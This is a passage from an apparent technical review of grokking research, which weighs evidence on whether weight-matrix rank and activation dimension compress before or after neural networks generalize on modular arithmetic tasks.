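The onset of grokking varied so much between runs that the result for $W_{\rm in}$ at rank 32 is only weak evidence that the cap has no effect. The standard deviations were 5,730 steps with the cap and 4,095 in the control. If we treat the two groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 250 steps extends about 7,400 steps in either direction. An experiment of this size might not have detected an effect even if the cap had sped up grokking by a third or slowed it by half.

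The failures with the embedding are much harder to attribute to luck. If the caps made no difference and ten successes fell at random among the 25 factorized runs, the chance that all five control runs would be among them is about 0.5%. Among the capped runs, however, four networks succeeded at rank 24 and only one at rank 32, even though the limit is looser at rank 32. If the two caps were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven in either direction would arise about 20% of the time. This difference may be due to chance, but it makes the exact success rate at any one cap unreliable.

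The runs with capped embeddings that failed to grok may only have been delayed. Mehendale and Chopra trained their main transformers for 25,000 steps and give no separate length for the capped runs. If those runs were equally long, an embedding cap that delayed the average onset by 40% would have pushed it past the end of training. The failed embedding runs had an average test accuracy of about 12–15%. They might never have grokked, or they might have grokked later, since the ordinary transformers also averaged only 16% as late as 3,000 steps before their onset.

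For $W_{\rm in}$, the final accuracies suggest that the rank limit delayed generalization. At rank 16, the overall average was 94.5%, so the two runs that missed the 95% threshold must have averaged at least 86%. They had mostly generalized by the end and might have passed the threshold with more training.

A limited training budget also biases the average onsets, because they cover only the runs that grokked. This bias accounts for the apparent speed-up from capping embeddings at rank 24. The four capped runs that grokked did so at step 16,312 on average, compared with 18,050 for the control. The fifth had not grokked when the budget ran out at step 25,000. Counting it as grokking at that step, the earliest possible, raises the capped average to 18,050, the same as the control.

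Even with many more runs, capping the rank from the first step would differ from letting it fall during training. Three thousand steps before the onset, the outputs of an ordinary transformer still depend on at least 27 directions of each matrix that Mehendale and Chopra tested. A cap of 16 therefore removes directions that the network would be using at that stage, even though the finished solution would fit within the cap. The network may need a higher rank to find the solution than to represent it.

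Compression could still drive the last stage of grokking despite these results. Testing this would require capping the rank after memorization, for example at step 5,000, or lowering the cap gradually as the onset approaches.

### Caps and a penalty on the MLP

In the MLP, the onset came steadily later as Mehendale and Chopra lowered the rank cap. Each row of the table averages three runs on addition modulo 97. Because the measurements are 500 steps apart, the onsets are slightly later than those from the finer measurements given earlier.

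| Model of $W_1$ | Average onset | Final test accuracy | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfactorized | 12,833 | 100.0% | 104.9 |
| Inner dimension 128 (control) | 2,000 | 99.9% | 89.1 |
| 96 | 2,167 | 100.0% | 63.0 |
| 64 | 2,667 | 100.0% | 46.0 |
| 48 | 3,167 | 100.0% | 38.0 |
| 32 | 4,500 | 99.5% | 29.5 |
| 16 | none | 55.3% | 15.8 |
| 8 | none | 27.8% | 8.0 |

The same order held for inner dimensions of 128, 64 and 32 on the two other tasks. Mehendale and Chopra rely less on these delays than on the transformer results because the ordinary MLP uses nearly all of its 128 directions, so any cap interferes with its usual solution. But a network limited to 32 directions still reached 99.5% accuracy, so the MLP can evidently solve the task at a much lower rank than it uses without a cap, though it takes longer.

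The cap may also slow learning for a reason unrelated to rank. If the two factors start with entries of equal size, matching the variance of $W_1$ requires entries of about 0.30 at $r=128$ and 0.42 at $r=32$. Early in training, AdamW moves each entry by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. Each entry of the product is a sum of $r$ terms. At $r=32$ there are a quarter as many terms as at $r=128$, and each changes 1.4 times as much, so the product moves between 1.4 and 2.8 times more slowly, depending on how far the terms reinforce one another. The measured delay was a factor of 2.5, which is within this range. Repeating the experiment with a learning rate adjusted for $r$ would show how much of the delay comes from the rank limit itself.

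In the factorized control, which had no rank limit, the product's effective rank started at 93, dipped to 77 around step 330 and then rose to 106 at the onset of generalization. It fell only afterward, to 91 by step 8,000. The MLPs that generalized soonest did so while their effective rank was near its peak.

Mehendale and Chopra also trained models with $W_1$ unfactorized, adding the penalty $\lambda\|W_1\|_*$ to the loss from the first step. They did five runs at each value of $\lambda$. The table includes the unpenalized runs for comparison.

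| $\lambda$ | Runs that grokked | Average onset | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 12,700 | 104.9 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 5 of 5 | 12,800 | 103.5 |
| $3\times10^{-8}$ | 5 of 5 | 12,800 | 106.3 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 5 of 5 | 16,200 | 100.7 |
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0 of 5 | | 1.2 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0 of 5 | | 110.8 |

These penalty strengths are small because the squared-error gradients are also small. For a full-rank $W_1$, the gradient of the penalty has a norm of $\lambda\sqrt{128}$, or about $1.1\times10^{-6}$ at $\lambda=10^{-7}$. In the unpenalized networks, the full gradient of the ordinary loss had a norm of $3.4\times10^{-6}$ at step 20,000.

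At $\lambda=10^{-7}$, the penalty compressed $W_1$ well before generalization. At step 11,500, the effective rank of $W_1$ was 78.5, versus 115.9 without the penalty, yet generalization began 3,500 steps later than it did without the penalty. This delay is about eight times the standard deviation between runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. By the end of training, the effective rank had risen to 100.7, reversing much of the early compression.

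However, only one penalty strength gave a usable test, since weaker penalties had little effect and stronger ones stopped the network from learning. The penalty also shrinks all the singular values, including those of the useful directions, and this MLP's outputs depend strongly on the size of its weights. The delay could therefore come from the smaller weights rather than the lower rank. Training a network with the same reduction in norm, but with its singular values kept in their usual proportions, would distinguish between these explanations.

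### Low-Rank Decay and normalized attention

Most results that favour imposing low rank come from networks in which ordinary weight decay does little. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) studies transformers that normalize their queries and keys. Attention compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others to determine how much information to take from each. After normalization, only the directions of these vectors matter, so multiplying the query matrix $W_Q$ by any positive number doesn't change the network's output.

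Write such a matrix as $W=\rho\,\Theta$, where $\rho$ is its overall size and $\Theta$ has size one. The loss depends only on $\Theta$. Changing $\rho$ alone has no effect on the loss, so the gradient must be perpendicular to $W$:

$$\langle\nabla\ell(W),\,W\rangle=0.$$

Ordinary weight decay subtracts a multiple of $W$, so it changes $\rho$ but leaves $\Theta$, and therefore the ratios between the singular values, unchanged.

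Weight decay lowers the rank of an ordinary layer indirectly, because it weakens the layer's outputs and gradient updates then restore only the useful directions. If a layer's outputs don't depend on the scale of its weights, shrinking the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so decay creates no error for the gradient updates to correct.

Li notes that this argument is exact only in an idealized setting. Each gradient step changes a smaller matrix's direction more, so decay can still affect learning indirectly. Decay also has its usual effect on any part of the network that depends on scale.

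Low-Rank Decay replaces the uniform shrinking with a subtraction. If $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition, the matrix $P=UV^{\top}$ has the same directions with every singular value set to 1. The update is

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\lambda\,\frac{\|W\|}{\|P\|}\,P,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It subtracts the same amount from every singular value, as a nuclear-norm penalty would, but scales that amount to the size of the matrix so that the update does not overwhelm small weights. In the earlier example with singular values of 4, 4 and six of 0.5, subtracting 0.25 from every value lowers the effective rank from 4.8 to 3.8, and subtracting 0.5 lowers it to 2.

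Computing a singular value decomposition at every step is slow, so Li approximates $P$ by dividing $W$ by its norm and repeatedly applying a formula that changes each singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$. Repeating the formula moves the values toward 1, but very small ones remain far from 1 after a few repetitions. For example, a value of 0.01 reaches only 0.076 after five. With so few repetitions, the update removes much less from the weakest directions than the exact nuclear-norm version would.

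The test used a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97. When trained on 40% of the addition table, the network with Low-Rank Decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the network with ordinary decay was still below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 within the first 500 steps under Low-Rank Decay and stayed near 25 under ordinary decay. Li then varied the training share from 30% to 80% and the decay strength from 0.0001 to 0.05. Low-Rank Decay succeeded in more of these combinations than ordinary decay, particularly with 40–60% of the data.

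Here the compression does come before generalization, as it must if compression causes generalization, but the baseline is weak. The strongest ordinary weight decay in the grid was 0.05, while transformers on this task usually use 1.0. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers failed to grok within 25,000 steps even at decays of 0.1 and 0.3, so a network with less decay would not be expected to grok by step 3,000. A fair comparison would include an ordinary decay of 1.0.

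The two methods also act on different matrices. Li applied ordinary decay to nearly all the weights, including the embedding, but Low-Rank Decay only to the attention and MLP matrices inside the transformer blocks. Exempting the embedding from Low-Rank Decay might help by itself, since Mehendale and Chopra's transformers responded so badly to embedding caps. Li calls the work a preliminary draft, acknowledges that it lacks results from multiple random starts, and does not claim to have shown that rank collapse causes generalization.

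### Nuclear-norm penalties when the target is low-rank

The clearest case for imposing low rank is a task whose correct answer is a low-rank matrix. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau argue that if a solution with some property generalizes, a small penalty favouring that property can produce grokking. The property can be low rank, encouraged by a nuclear-norm penalty, or sparsity, encouraged by a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

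Matrix completion shows why the choice of penalty matters. In the earlier multiplication-table example, with rows (4, 2) and (2, $x$), the nuclear norm is smallest at the right answer, $x=1$. If a network trains the matrix directly, as a single layer, ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared entries, $24+x^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$. In this shallow case, the researchers find that weight decay alone can cause an abrupt change in test error without generalization, and that a nuclear-norm penalty is needed to generalize.

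Their theorem also predicts how long the wait should be. Suppose training minimizes $g+\beta h$, where $g$ is the training loss, $h$ is the penalty and $\beta$ is its strength, using a learning rate $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is small, the weights first move to a nearby point that fits the training data. From there, with $d$ the distance to the nearest minimum of the combined objective, the number of further steps the theorem gives for bringing the penalty close to its minimum is

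$$\Delta t=\frac{d^2}{\alpha\beta\eta},$$

where $\eta$ here sets the allowed error. Halving either the learning rate or the penalty strength doubles the wait. The formula applies to any suitable penalty, but it gives the time to generalization only if a small penalty also means good test performance. In matrix completion with a low-rank target and enough visible entries, there is good reason to believe that it does. For modular addition, experiments have to show it.

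The researchers trained an MLP on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. The MLP looks up an embedding for each number, multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and passes the result through a ReLU layer. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the MLP grokked, and stronger penalties or higher learning rates shortened the delay, as the theorem predicts.

Penalizing the absolute values or the squares of the weights had the same effect, so the experiment shows that several forms of regularization can move a network from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one. It doesn't single out low rank as the cause. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm even increased while the network generalized.

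This result does not necessarily conflict with the delay that Mehendale and Chopra measured. Notsawo and colleagues compared weaker and stronger penalties in a setting where regularization drives the move away from memorization. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP groks at almost the same step with or without weight decay, so a penalty can do little to help it. Its squared-error loss is also lower when the network keeps nearly every frequency, so a push toward low rank works against minimizing that loss.

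### Matrices that cannot lose rank

In *Directions That Don't Drift*, Guerrero (2026) prevented the query and key matrices from losing rank while training a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. After every update, the method replaces each attention head's 128 × 32 query and key matrices with the nearest matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. All 32 singular values of each matrix then equal 1, so its effective rank is 32 throughout training. The product $W_QW_K^{\top}$, which determines a head's attention scores, also has 32 singular values equal to 1, so multiplying the two matrices cannot reduce the effective rank either.

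Weight decay has no effect on these matrices, because the method restores their singular values to 1, which undoes any uniform shrinking. The other weights keep an ordinary decay of 1.0 and can compress.

Guerrero ran two studies of 20,000 epochs with five random starts each. The second used a short warm-up and a faster-adapting average of squared gradients to stabilize training. It also included networks whose query and key matrices were frozen at their random starting values, again with all singular values equal to 1.

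| Query and key matrices | First study: grokked | Median onset | Second study: grokked | Median onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 5 of 5 | 4,985 | 5 of 5 | 2,230 |
| Singular values fixed, directions trained | 4 of 5 | 8,785 | 2 of 5 | 8,840 |
| Frozen from the start | | | 4 of 5 | 1,932 |

The onset here is the first measurement at which test accuracy reaches 95%. Six of the ten networks with fixed singular values and trainable directions reached that threshold, so a transformer can grok without any fall in the rank of its query and key matrices. However, the networks with fixed singular values were slower and less reliable than the normal ones. In the second study, their accuracy over the final 5,000 epochs averaged 82%, compared with 95% for normal training, a statistically significant difference.

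The slower grokking probably doesn't show that falling rank helps. The frozen networks' query and key matrices could not lose rank either, yet four of the five networks grokked, with a slightly earlier median onset than normal training. The special optimizer that trains the directions is a more likely cause. In one run whose accuracy had collapsed, it was still rotating the matrices by about 26° per step late in training.

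Training was unstable in every variant, even without the constraint: networks that had memorized the training data repeatedly fell back to chance and recovered. Guerrero first ran each variant once, and the constrained network finished at 97% while the normal one finished at 61%. When he repeated the normal run with identical settings and the same random seed, it also finished at 97%. A comparison of single runs, such as the evidence for fast grokking under Low-Rank Decay, can therefore be badly misleading.

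Guerrero concludes that the change in weight norm responsible for grokking takes place in the embedding, the MLP blocks and the output layers. His experiment doesn't establish this, because he did not constrain those matrices in the same way. He constrained the matrices where a fall in rank was least likely to matter. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformer, the query and key matrices have low rank because of the architecture, not because of grokking. Guerrero's network has two layers and reads its answer from all three positions, so its attention is less restricted, but most of the compression associated with grokking still occurs outside attention.

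### Experiments that could reconcile the results

The two sets of results are consistent if low-rank penalties help by removing memorized answers and rank caps hurt by limiting the search for a better solution. A network with too little regularization can stay at its memorizing solution for a long time, and a nuclear-norm penalty can push it away from that solution. A network that already has enough weight decay, or that groks without any, gains little from the penalty. A soft penalty also allows a useful direction to grow back, while a cap does not. This account explains the direction of most of the effects, but nobody has tested it in a single network.

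A good first test would compare Low-Rank Decay with well-tuned weight decay on the standard transformer. Both methods should act on the same matrices, and each needs enough random starts to detect a difference of a few thousand steps. If Low-Rank Decay still did better, a further control could shrink each matrix to the same norm as Low-Rank Decay does, while preserving the proportions between its singular values. Any advantage over that control would have to come from changes in those proportions.

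Another useful experiment would prevent $W_{\rm in}$ from losing rank, since the clearest compression at the onset occurs there. An experimenter could restore the proportions of its singular values after every step but let its overall size shrink under weight decay. If the transformer still grokked on time, the compression of that matrix would be unnecessary. However, attention already confines the input of $W_{\rm in}$ to a few directions, so a full-rank $W_{\rm in}$ could still act like a low-rank one on the inputs it receives. Detecting this would require measuring the activations.

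## The dimension of hidden activations and its timing

A full-rank $W_{\rm in}$ can act like a low-rank one because its outputs depend on its inputs as well as its weights. Researchers measure the dimension of the resulting cloud of hidden vectors from its covariance matrix $C$. Measures such as the participation ratio then use the eigenvalues of $C$, which are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, in place of the squared singular values.

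If a layer simply multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the covariance of its output is

$$C_{\rm out}=W\,C_{\rm in}\,W^{\top}.$$

An 8 × 8 matrix $W$ whose singular values all equal 1 has effective rank 8. If the input varies equally in eight directions, the output also has dimension 8. If training then changes an earlier layer so that the input varies in only two directions, the output's dimension falls to 2, although $W$ has not changed. Conversely, when the input varies in only two directions, weight decay can remove the other six from $W$, which lowers its rank from 8 to 2 without changing the activations.

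### Early measurements

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) linked grokking to the rank of activations in deep networks. They trained MLPs with up to 12 layers of 400 ReLU units to recognize handwritten digits, and induced grokking by starting from weights eight times their usual size. With few training images, test accuracy began to rise as the feature rank (the rank of the activation covariance) began to fall. Yunis later found that the weights of such a network behave similarly.

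Fan and colleagues' feature rank counts every eigenvalue above a tiny tolerance. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the tolerance for a 400 × 400 matrix would be about 0.005% of the largest eigenvalue, so a direction counts in full until its variance has almost vanished. An entropy or a participation ratio would show sooner that variance was concentrating in fewer directions. Fan and colleagues compared the curves by eye and did not measure a lag.

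With 7,000 training images, the 12-layer network's test accuracy rose in two stages. During the first, the network was still fitting its training data, and the feature rank, which had been falling since the start, rose along with test accuracy. During the second, after training accuracy had levelled off, test accuracy rose sharply and the rank fell again. Only this second stage resembles grokking, but the first shows that activations can gain dimensions while a network is getting better at new examples.

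Fan and colleagues trained networks of the same depth on two amounts of data, and the networks generalized at different times. Their feature rank curves differed clearly, but their weight norm curves nearly overlapped.

*Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) measured a different kind of dimension, the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud of activations, even if the cloud is curved. Suppose a network represents each sum $a+b$ by the cosines and sines of four frequencies. The points lie on one closed curve that winds through eight dimensions. Their participation ratio can be as high as 8, but the intrinsic dimension of the curve is 1.

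Their estimate uses each point's two nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional cloud of even density, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the chance that the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first is

$$\mu^{-d}.$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of cases. In eight dimensions, this happens in only one case in 256. Fitting the formula to the observed distances gives an estimate of $d$.

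Brown and colleagues trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division, varying the weight decay and the share of the data used for training. The intrinsic dimension of the last layer dropped suddenly as test accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in the networks that grokked and 16.2 in those that still had low accuracy after 40,000 steps. In some slow runs, the dimension spiked as grokking began and then fell below its earlier plateau. Brown and colleagues suggest that the network was escaping from a local minimum. The hidden vectors may instead have briefly held both the memorized answers and the new solution.

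Later work found a similar rise and fall. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the local dimension of a transformer's last hidden layer rose over the first few thousand steps of learning modular addition and then dropped in the runs that grokked. In two runs with too little data to generalize, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), the local dimension of a transformer's representations reached 20–25 during memorization and dropped to about 5 at the grokking step. In these results, the dimension fell close to the onset of grokking.

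### A lead of 1,020 steps

Two 2026 preprints report that activations lose dimensions before the network generalizes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1.0. The first author, Truong Xuan Khanh, also wrote the study of embeddings discussed earlier. The group tracked the normalized spectral entropy of the last hidden layer, which is the entropy of the variance shares divided by its maximum, $\ln 128$:

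$$\tilde H=\frac{-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j}{\ln 128},\qquad q_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\sum_k\mu_k},$$

where $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of $C$. The corresponding effective dimension is $128^{\tilde H}$. On average, $\tilde H$ fell from about 0.78 at the start of training, or 44 dimensions, to 0.609 at the onset, or 19 dimensions. The onset here is the first step with 99% test accuracy, which came at step 14,360 on average. The results hardly depended on whether the researchers computed the entropy from training or test examples.

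Truong and colleagues write that the entropy fell below 0.609 before the onset in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. But they chose 0.609 because it was the average entropy at the onset, so unless every run had the same value, some must still have been above it at that step. The values in the ten runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In a further set of five runs, three were still above 0.609 at the onset, with values of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. Truong and colleagues describe the fall as monotone, so these three runs cannot have crossed the threshold earlier.

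The paper's main results section bases the 1,020-step lead on a different event, the first time the entropy falls by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. Such a fall removes about a fifth of the effective dimensions. The fall came before the onset in all ten runs, which is better evidence of a lead than the threshold. The entropy had already been declining slowly since about step 200, so this event marks a faster period within a longer decline.

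The preprint doesn't give the test accuracy at that event, and it may have been well above chance. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers averaged 34% test accuracy about 1,900 steps before the onset. If Truong and colleagues' networks followed a similar curve, entropy would have fallen quickly while accuracy was already climbing. Their networks trained on less data, so the comparison is only approximate.

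The lead was also less consistent on another task, composing permutations of five objects. All ten networks grokked, but the fast fall came first in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute this to their 1,000-step window, which is long compared with an average onset at step 4,380.

They also use the entropy to forecast the onset. Their formula explains about half of the variation in the time remaining until the onset, and its 95% prediction interval extends about 6,000 steps on either side, six times the reported lead. The average forecast error is 4.1%, but this figure is for forecasts made one step before the onset.

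### What mixing the representations changes

To test whether the fall in entropy helps cause generalization, Truong and colleagues mixed each hidden vector with that of the next example in the batch:

$$\tilde z_i=0.9\,z_i+0.1\,z_{i+1}.$$

The network had to give the right answer for example $i$ from both the original and the mixed vector. This delayed the average onset by 5,020 steps (p = 0.044). In 30 further runs, the weights were also rescaled at every step to match the norm of the unmixed networks. Of these runs, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, with an average delay of 8,304 steps.

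They describe mixing as a way to stop the covariance from collapsing, but mixing doesn't raise the dimension of the vectors directly. If neighbouring examples in a batch are independent, the covariance of the mixed vectors is

$$(0.9^2+0.1^2)\,C=0.82\,C.$$

Every variance shrinks by 18%, so each one's share of the total stays the same, and so does the dimension. Any effect on the dimension must come from how the network learns to handle mixed inputs. Mixing also makes the training task harder, which could delay generalization regardless of any change in the dimension. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may change the gradients and AdamW's behaviour in ways they did not control for.

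Matching the norms makes it unlikely that a difference in weight norm caused the delay, but the paper reports no runs that rescaled the weights without mixing, so the rescaling could account for some of the longer delay. The paper also states that mixing kept the entropy from falling below 0.609, and that all ten networks trained with mixing alone still grokked. If both statements are correct, a network can generalize without crossing the threshold.

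Low entropy was not sufficient either. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the transformer's threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs lack a built-in tendency to learn periodic features. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gromov, Mehendale and Chopra, and Truong himself all trained MLPs that learned modular addition.

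### A lead of more than 200,000 steps

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) reports a far longer lead. Kazanskii trained an MLP with three residual blocks, each followed by LayerNorm, on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, and recorded when the participation ratio of each layer's activation covariance fell below half its initial value. In the deepest hidden layer, this happened between steps 15,000 and 25,000, while the networks generalized between steps 250,000 and 500,000. In the four of five runs that succeeded, the drop came an average of 264,300 steps before generalization.

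Kazanskii also describes a sharp fall in dimension close to the transition, after a long period in which the dimension "stays high". This must be a different event from the layer's loss of half its initial dimension early in training. Only the sharp fall, when the layer reorganizes abruptly as the network generalizes, resembles what Brown and colleagues saw.

The early fall may have little to do with generalization. With Kazanskii's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to 15% of their size by step 19,100, the average time of the early fall. The random features of the untrained network could therefore be fading while the network memorizes, much as the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ drops early in transformers. The early fall also came at nearly the same time in every run, with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, compared with 33,500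 for the onset. This analysis excludes the run that failed to generalize. If that run's dimension had also halved by step 25,000, the early fall would not be a sign that a network will generalize.

### A penalty on the smaller variances

Kazanskii's intervention is more informative than the lead. After an initial period of ordinary training, he added a penalty on all the variance outside the $d^*$ strongest directions, summed over the hidden layers:

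$$L=L_{\rm task}+\lambda\sum_{\rm layers}\;\sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j.$$

When the penalty started at step 2,000, the average onset of grokking in the MLP fell from step 362,100 to step 6,900, a 52-fold speed-up. The speed-up on modular division was 39-fold. Onset here means test accuracy above 99.9% for 100 consecutive steps.

He compared several values of the target dimension $d^*$, with ten runs each.

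| Target dimension | Average onset | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (5 runs) | 362,100 | 111,000 |
| 2 | 17,000 | 16,300 |
| 4 | 17,600 | 20,500 |
| 8 | 15,200 | 24,300 |
| 16 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| 48 | 14,500 | 18,100 |
| 64 | 7,000 | 1,300 |

Kazanskii concludes that targets of 8 or fewer compress the network too much. These targets gave later onsets than a target of 16, although still about 20 times earlier than without the penalty. But the onset with a target of 48 was almost as late as with a target of 8, and strong compression cannot explain that. The large standard deviations suggest that a few slow runs dominate these averages. For example, nine runs near step 7,500 and one near step 84,000 would give the figures for a target of 8.

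The penalty's start time also affected onset. With a target of 16, the average onset was 21,900 when the penalty started at step 500, 7,000 when it started at step 2,000, and 25,500 when it started at step 16,000. Kazanskii suggests that an early penalty disrupts useful representations before they form. On modular division, however, starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave the earliest average onsets.

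The speed-up of 52 times also depends on a weak baseline. When Kazanskii raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 and left out the penalty, all five runs grokked, and the average onset fell to 27,200 steps. Against this baseline, the speed-up is about four times. Even that may overstate the difference in a typical run. The standard deviation was 43,900 steps, and because onset times can't be negative, at least one run must have been very slow. If four runs grokked near step 7,600 and one near step 106,000, the average and standard deviation would be about the same, and most runs with strong decay would have been about as fast as those with the penalty.

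### Fewer dimensions or smaller activations

The penalty adds up raw variances, so a network can lower it without losing any dimensions. Halving every activation vector, for example, cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. LayerNorm limits this in the MLP by fixing the spread of the numbers within each vector before a learned rescaling. But the vectors of different examples can still become more alike, which shrinks the variances.

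As soon as the penalty began, the average distance between neighbouring vectors fell rapidly in both shallow and deep layers, even when Kazanskii scaled all the vectors to length one. The effective dimension also dropped sharply, but then partly recovered. Afterwards, the deepest layer kept more dimensions in networks with higher targets, yet test accuracy followed a similar course for targets from 8 to 64. If the number of dimensions controlled the speed of generalization, test accuracy should have differed more between these networks.

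None of the controls shrinks the activations while leaving their dimension alone. One could penalize the total variance, which would push all directions down together. Another option is to penalize only the share of variance outside the leading directions:

$$\frac{\sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j}{\sum_j\mu_j}.$$

Uniform shrinking would not change this quantity, so any speed-up would be better evidence that dimension matters.

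In transformers, the penalty helped less and sometimes did harm. With hidden vectors of 32 numbers, the best settings roughly halved the onset time on modular addition, from 66,400 to 33,000 steps. Kazanskii then used a target dimension of 4 in wider networks without retuning the penalty. All the ordinary networks grokked at widths of 64 and 128, but with the penalty only two of five grokked at width 64 and one of five at width 128. A target of 4 leaves room for two unpenalized frequencies, whereas Mehendale and Chopra's transformers used about four. Capping the rank of the embedding similarly prevented most networks from generalizing in time.

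### Measuring the network's Jacobian

Some accounts of grokking use neither the weights nor the activations but the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. For a network with one ReLU layer and no offsets, it is

$$J(x)=W_2\,D(x)\,W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active on input $x$ and a 0 for the others. The Jacobian can lose rank because fewer units are active, even if $W_1$ and $W_2$ stay the same. It can also have low rank at every input while the activations of different inputs together fill many dimensions.

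Truong describes a line of work based on a Jacobian-alignment score, in which transformers "construct-then-compress" and keep refining the solution after grokking. On this account, at least part of the compression follows generalization, which is more consistent with the lag in the weights than with compression long before generalization.

*GrokAlign* (2025) attributes grokking to Jacobian alignment. Its method penalizes the size of the Jacobians and can speed up or inhibit grokking. Part of its reasoning assumes that training minimizes the rank of the weight matrices, so the theory is not independent evidence that it does.

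### Why activations seem to lead and weights to lag

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites Brown and colleagues together with Kazanskii for a sharp drop in activation dimension "prior to or around" the onset of grokking. That phrase covers both a drop that coincides with the rise in accuracy and one that comes more than 200,000 steps earlier. The studies that report lags in the weights differ just as widely in which events they date.

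| Source | Object | Point in the fall | Test accuracy at onset | Timing of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | deepest hidden layer of an MLP | half of the initial dimension | above 99.9%, sustained | 264,300 steps before |
| Truong and colleagues | last hidden layer of a transformer | entropy falls by 0.05 within 1,000 steps | 99% | 1,020 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra | $W_{\rm in}$ of a transformer | steepest fall in effective rank | 95% | 905 steps after |
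| Truong | embedding of an MLP | 10% of the fall after the onset remains | 90% | 17,000–18,000 steps after |

The two studies that report leads (first two rows) use an earlier point in the fall and a later definition of the onset than the two that report lags (last two rows). These choices would produce this pattern of leads and lags even if activations and weights compressed at the same time.

The timing depends most on which point in the fall is measured. Measured from its start, the fall in the rank of $W_{\rm in}$ also leads the onset, by about 1,900 steps, which is longer than the lead that Truong and colleagues found in activations. In all ten of their runs, activations kept losing dimensions after the onset. The entropy fell by a further 0.039 on average, which takes the effective dimension from 19 to about 16. Kazanskii's rule would date this fall before the onset, because the dimension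 was by then already below 22, half of its initial 44. The rule for embeddings, which requires the dimension to be close to its floor, would date the same fall after the onset.

How long after is unknown. At the average rate of decline that Truong and colleagues report, a fall of 0.039 takes about 1,100 steps, so their measurements probably stopped soon after the networks generalized. The entropy was still falling at that point, so they did not observe a floor.

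The definition of the onset has a smaller effect, but it could remove a lead of about 1,000 steps. If test accuracy takes 1,000 steps to climb from 50% to 99%, an event that occurs 1,020 steps before accuracy reaches 99% occurs only 20 steps before it reaches 50%. The definition cannot plausibly explain Kazanskii's lead, which depends on counting the early loss of dimension.

It may still matter whether one measures activations or weights. Activations lose a direction as soon as the network stops sending signals along it, which could be well before weight decay erases that direction from the next weight matrix. The early fall in the output counts of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers is consistent with this, but those counts come from truncating the weights, so they do not show when the activations lost dimensions.

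Truong came closest to a direct comparison by recording activations and four weight matrices in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. All of these measurements were typically higher at the onset than at the end of training, so both activations and weights continued to compress after the networks generalized. However, his timing rule cannot detect whether one compressed before the other. Dating the start, steepest point and end of each fall in the same runs would show whether activations compress first. If they do, activations should reach all three points before the weights, and by the same number of steps whichever accuracy threshold defines the onset.

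## Low rank without generalization, and generalization without low rank

Low rank could plausibly help a network generalize because a low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters. A 128 × 512 matrix such as $W_{\rm in}$ has 65,536 at full rank but only 8,151 at rank 13. Thirteen of its columns can contain any numbers, which gives 13 × 128 = 1,664 parameters. Each of the other 499 columns is a linear combination of those 13 and needs only 13 coefficients, which adds 499 × 13 = 6,487.

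### What a generalization bound guarantees

Ledent and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. It limits the generalization gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers of width $w$ and weight matrices of rank $r$, the gap is small once the number of training examples is well above

$$w\,r\,L^2,$$

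ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. It also assumes that the loss has an upper limit and changes at a limited rate as the outputs change. For classification, Ledent and colleagues use a loss based on the margin. The error rate on new examples is then at most the gap plus the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin.

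Trained matrices seldom have low exact rank, so the full theorem replaces $r$ with a softer count for each layer:

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)^{p},\qquad 0<p\le 2.$$

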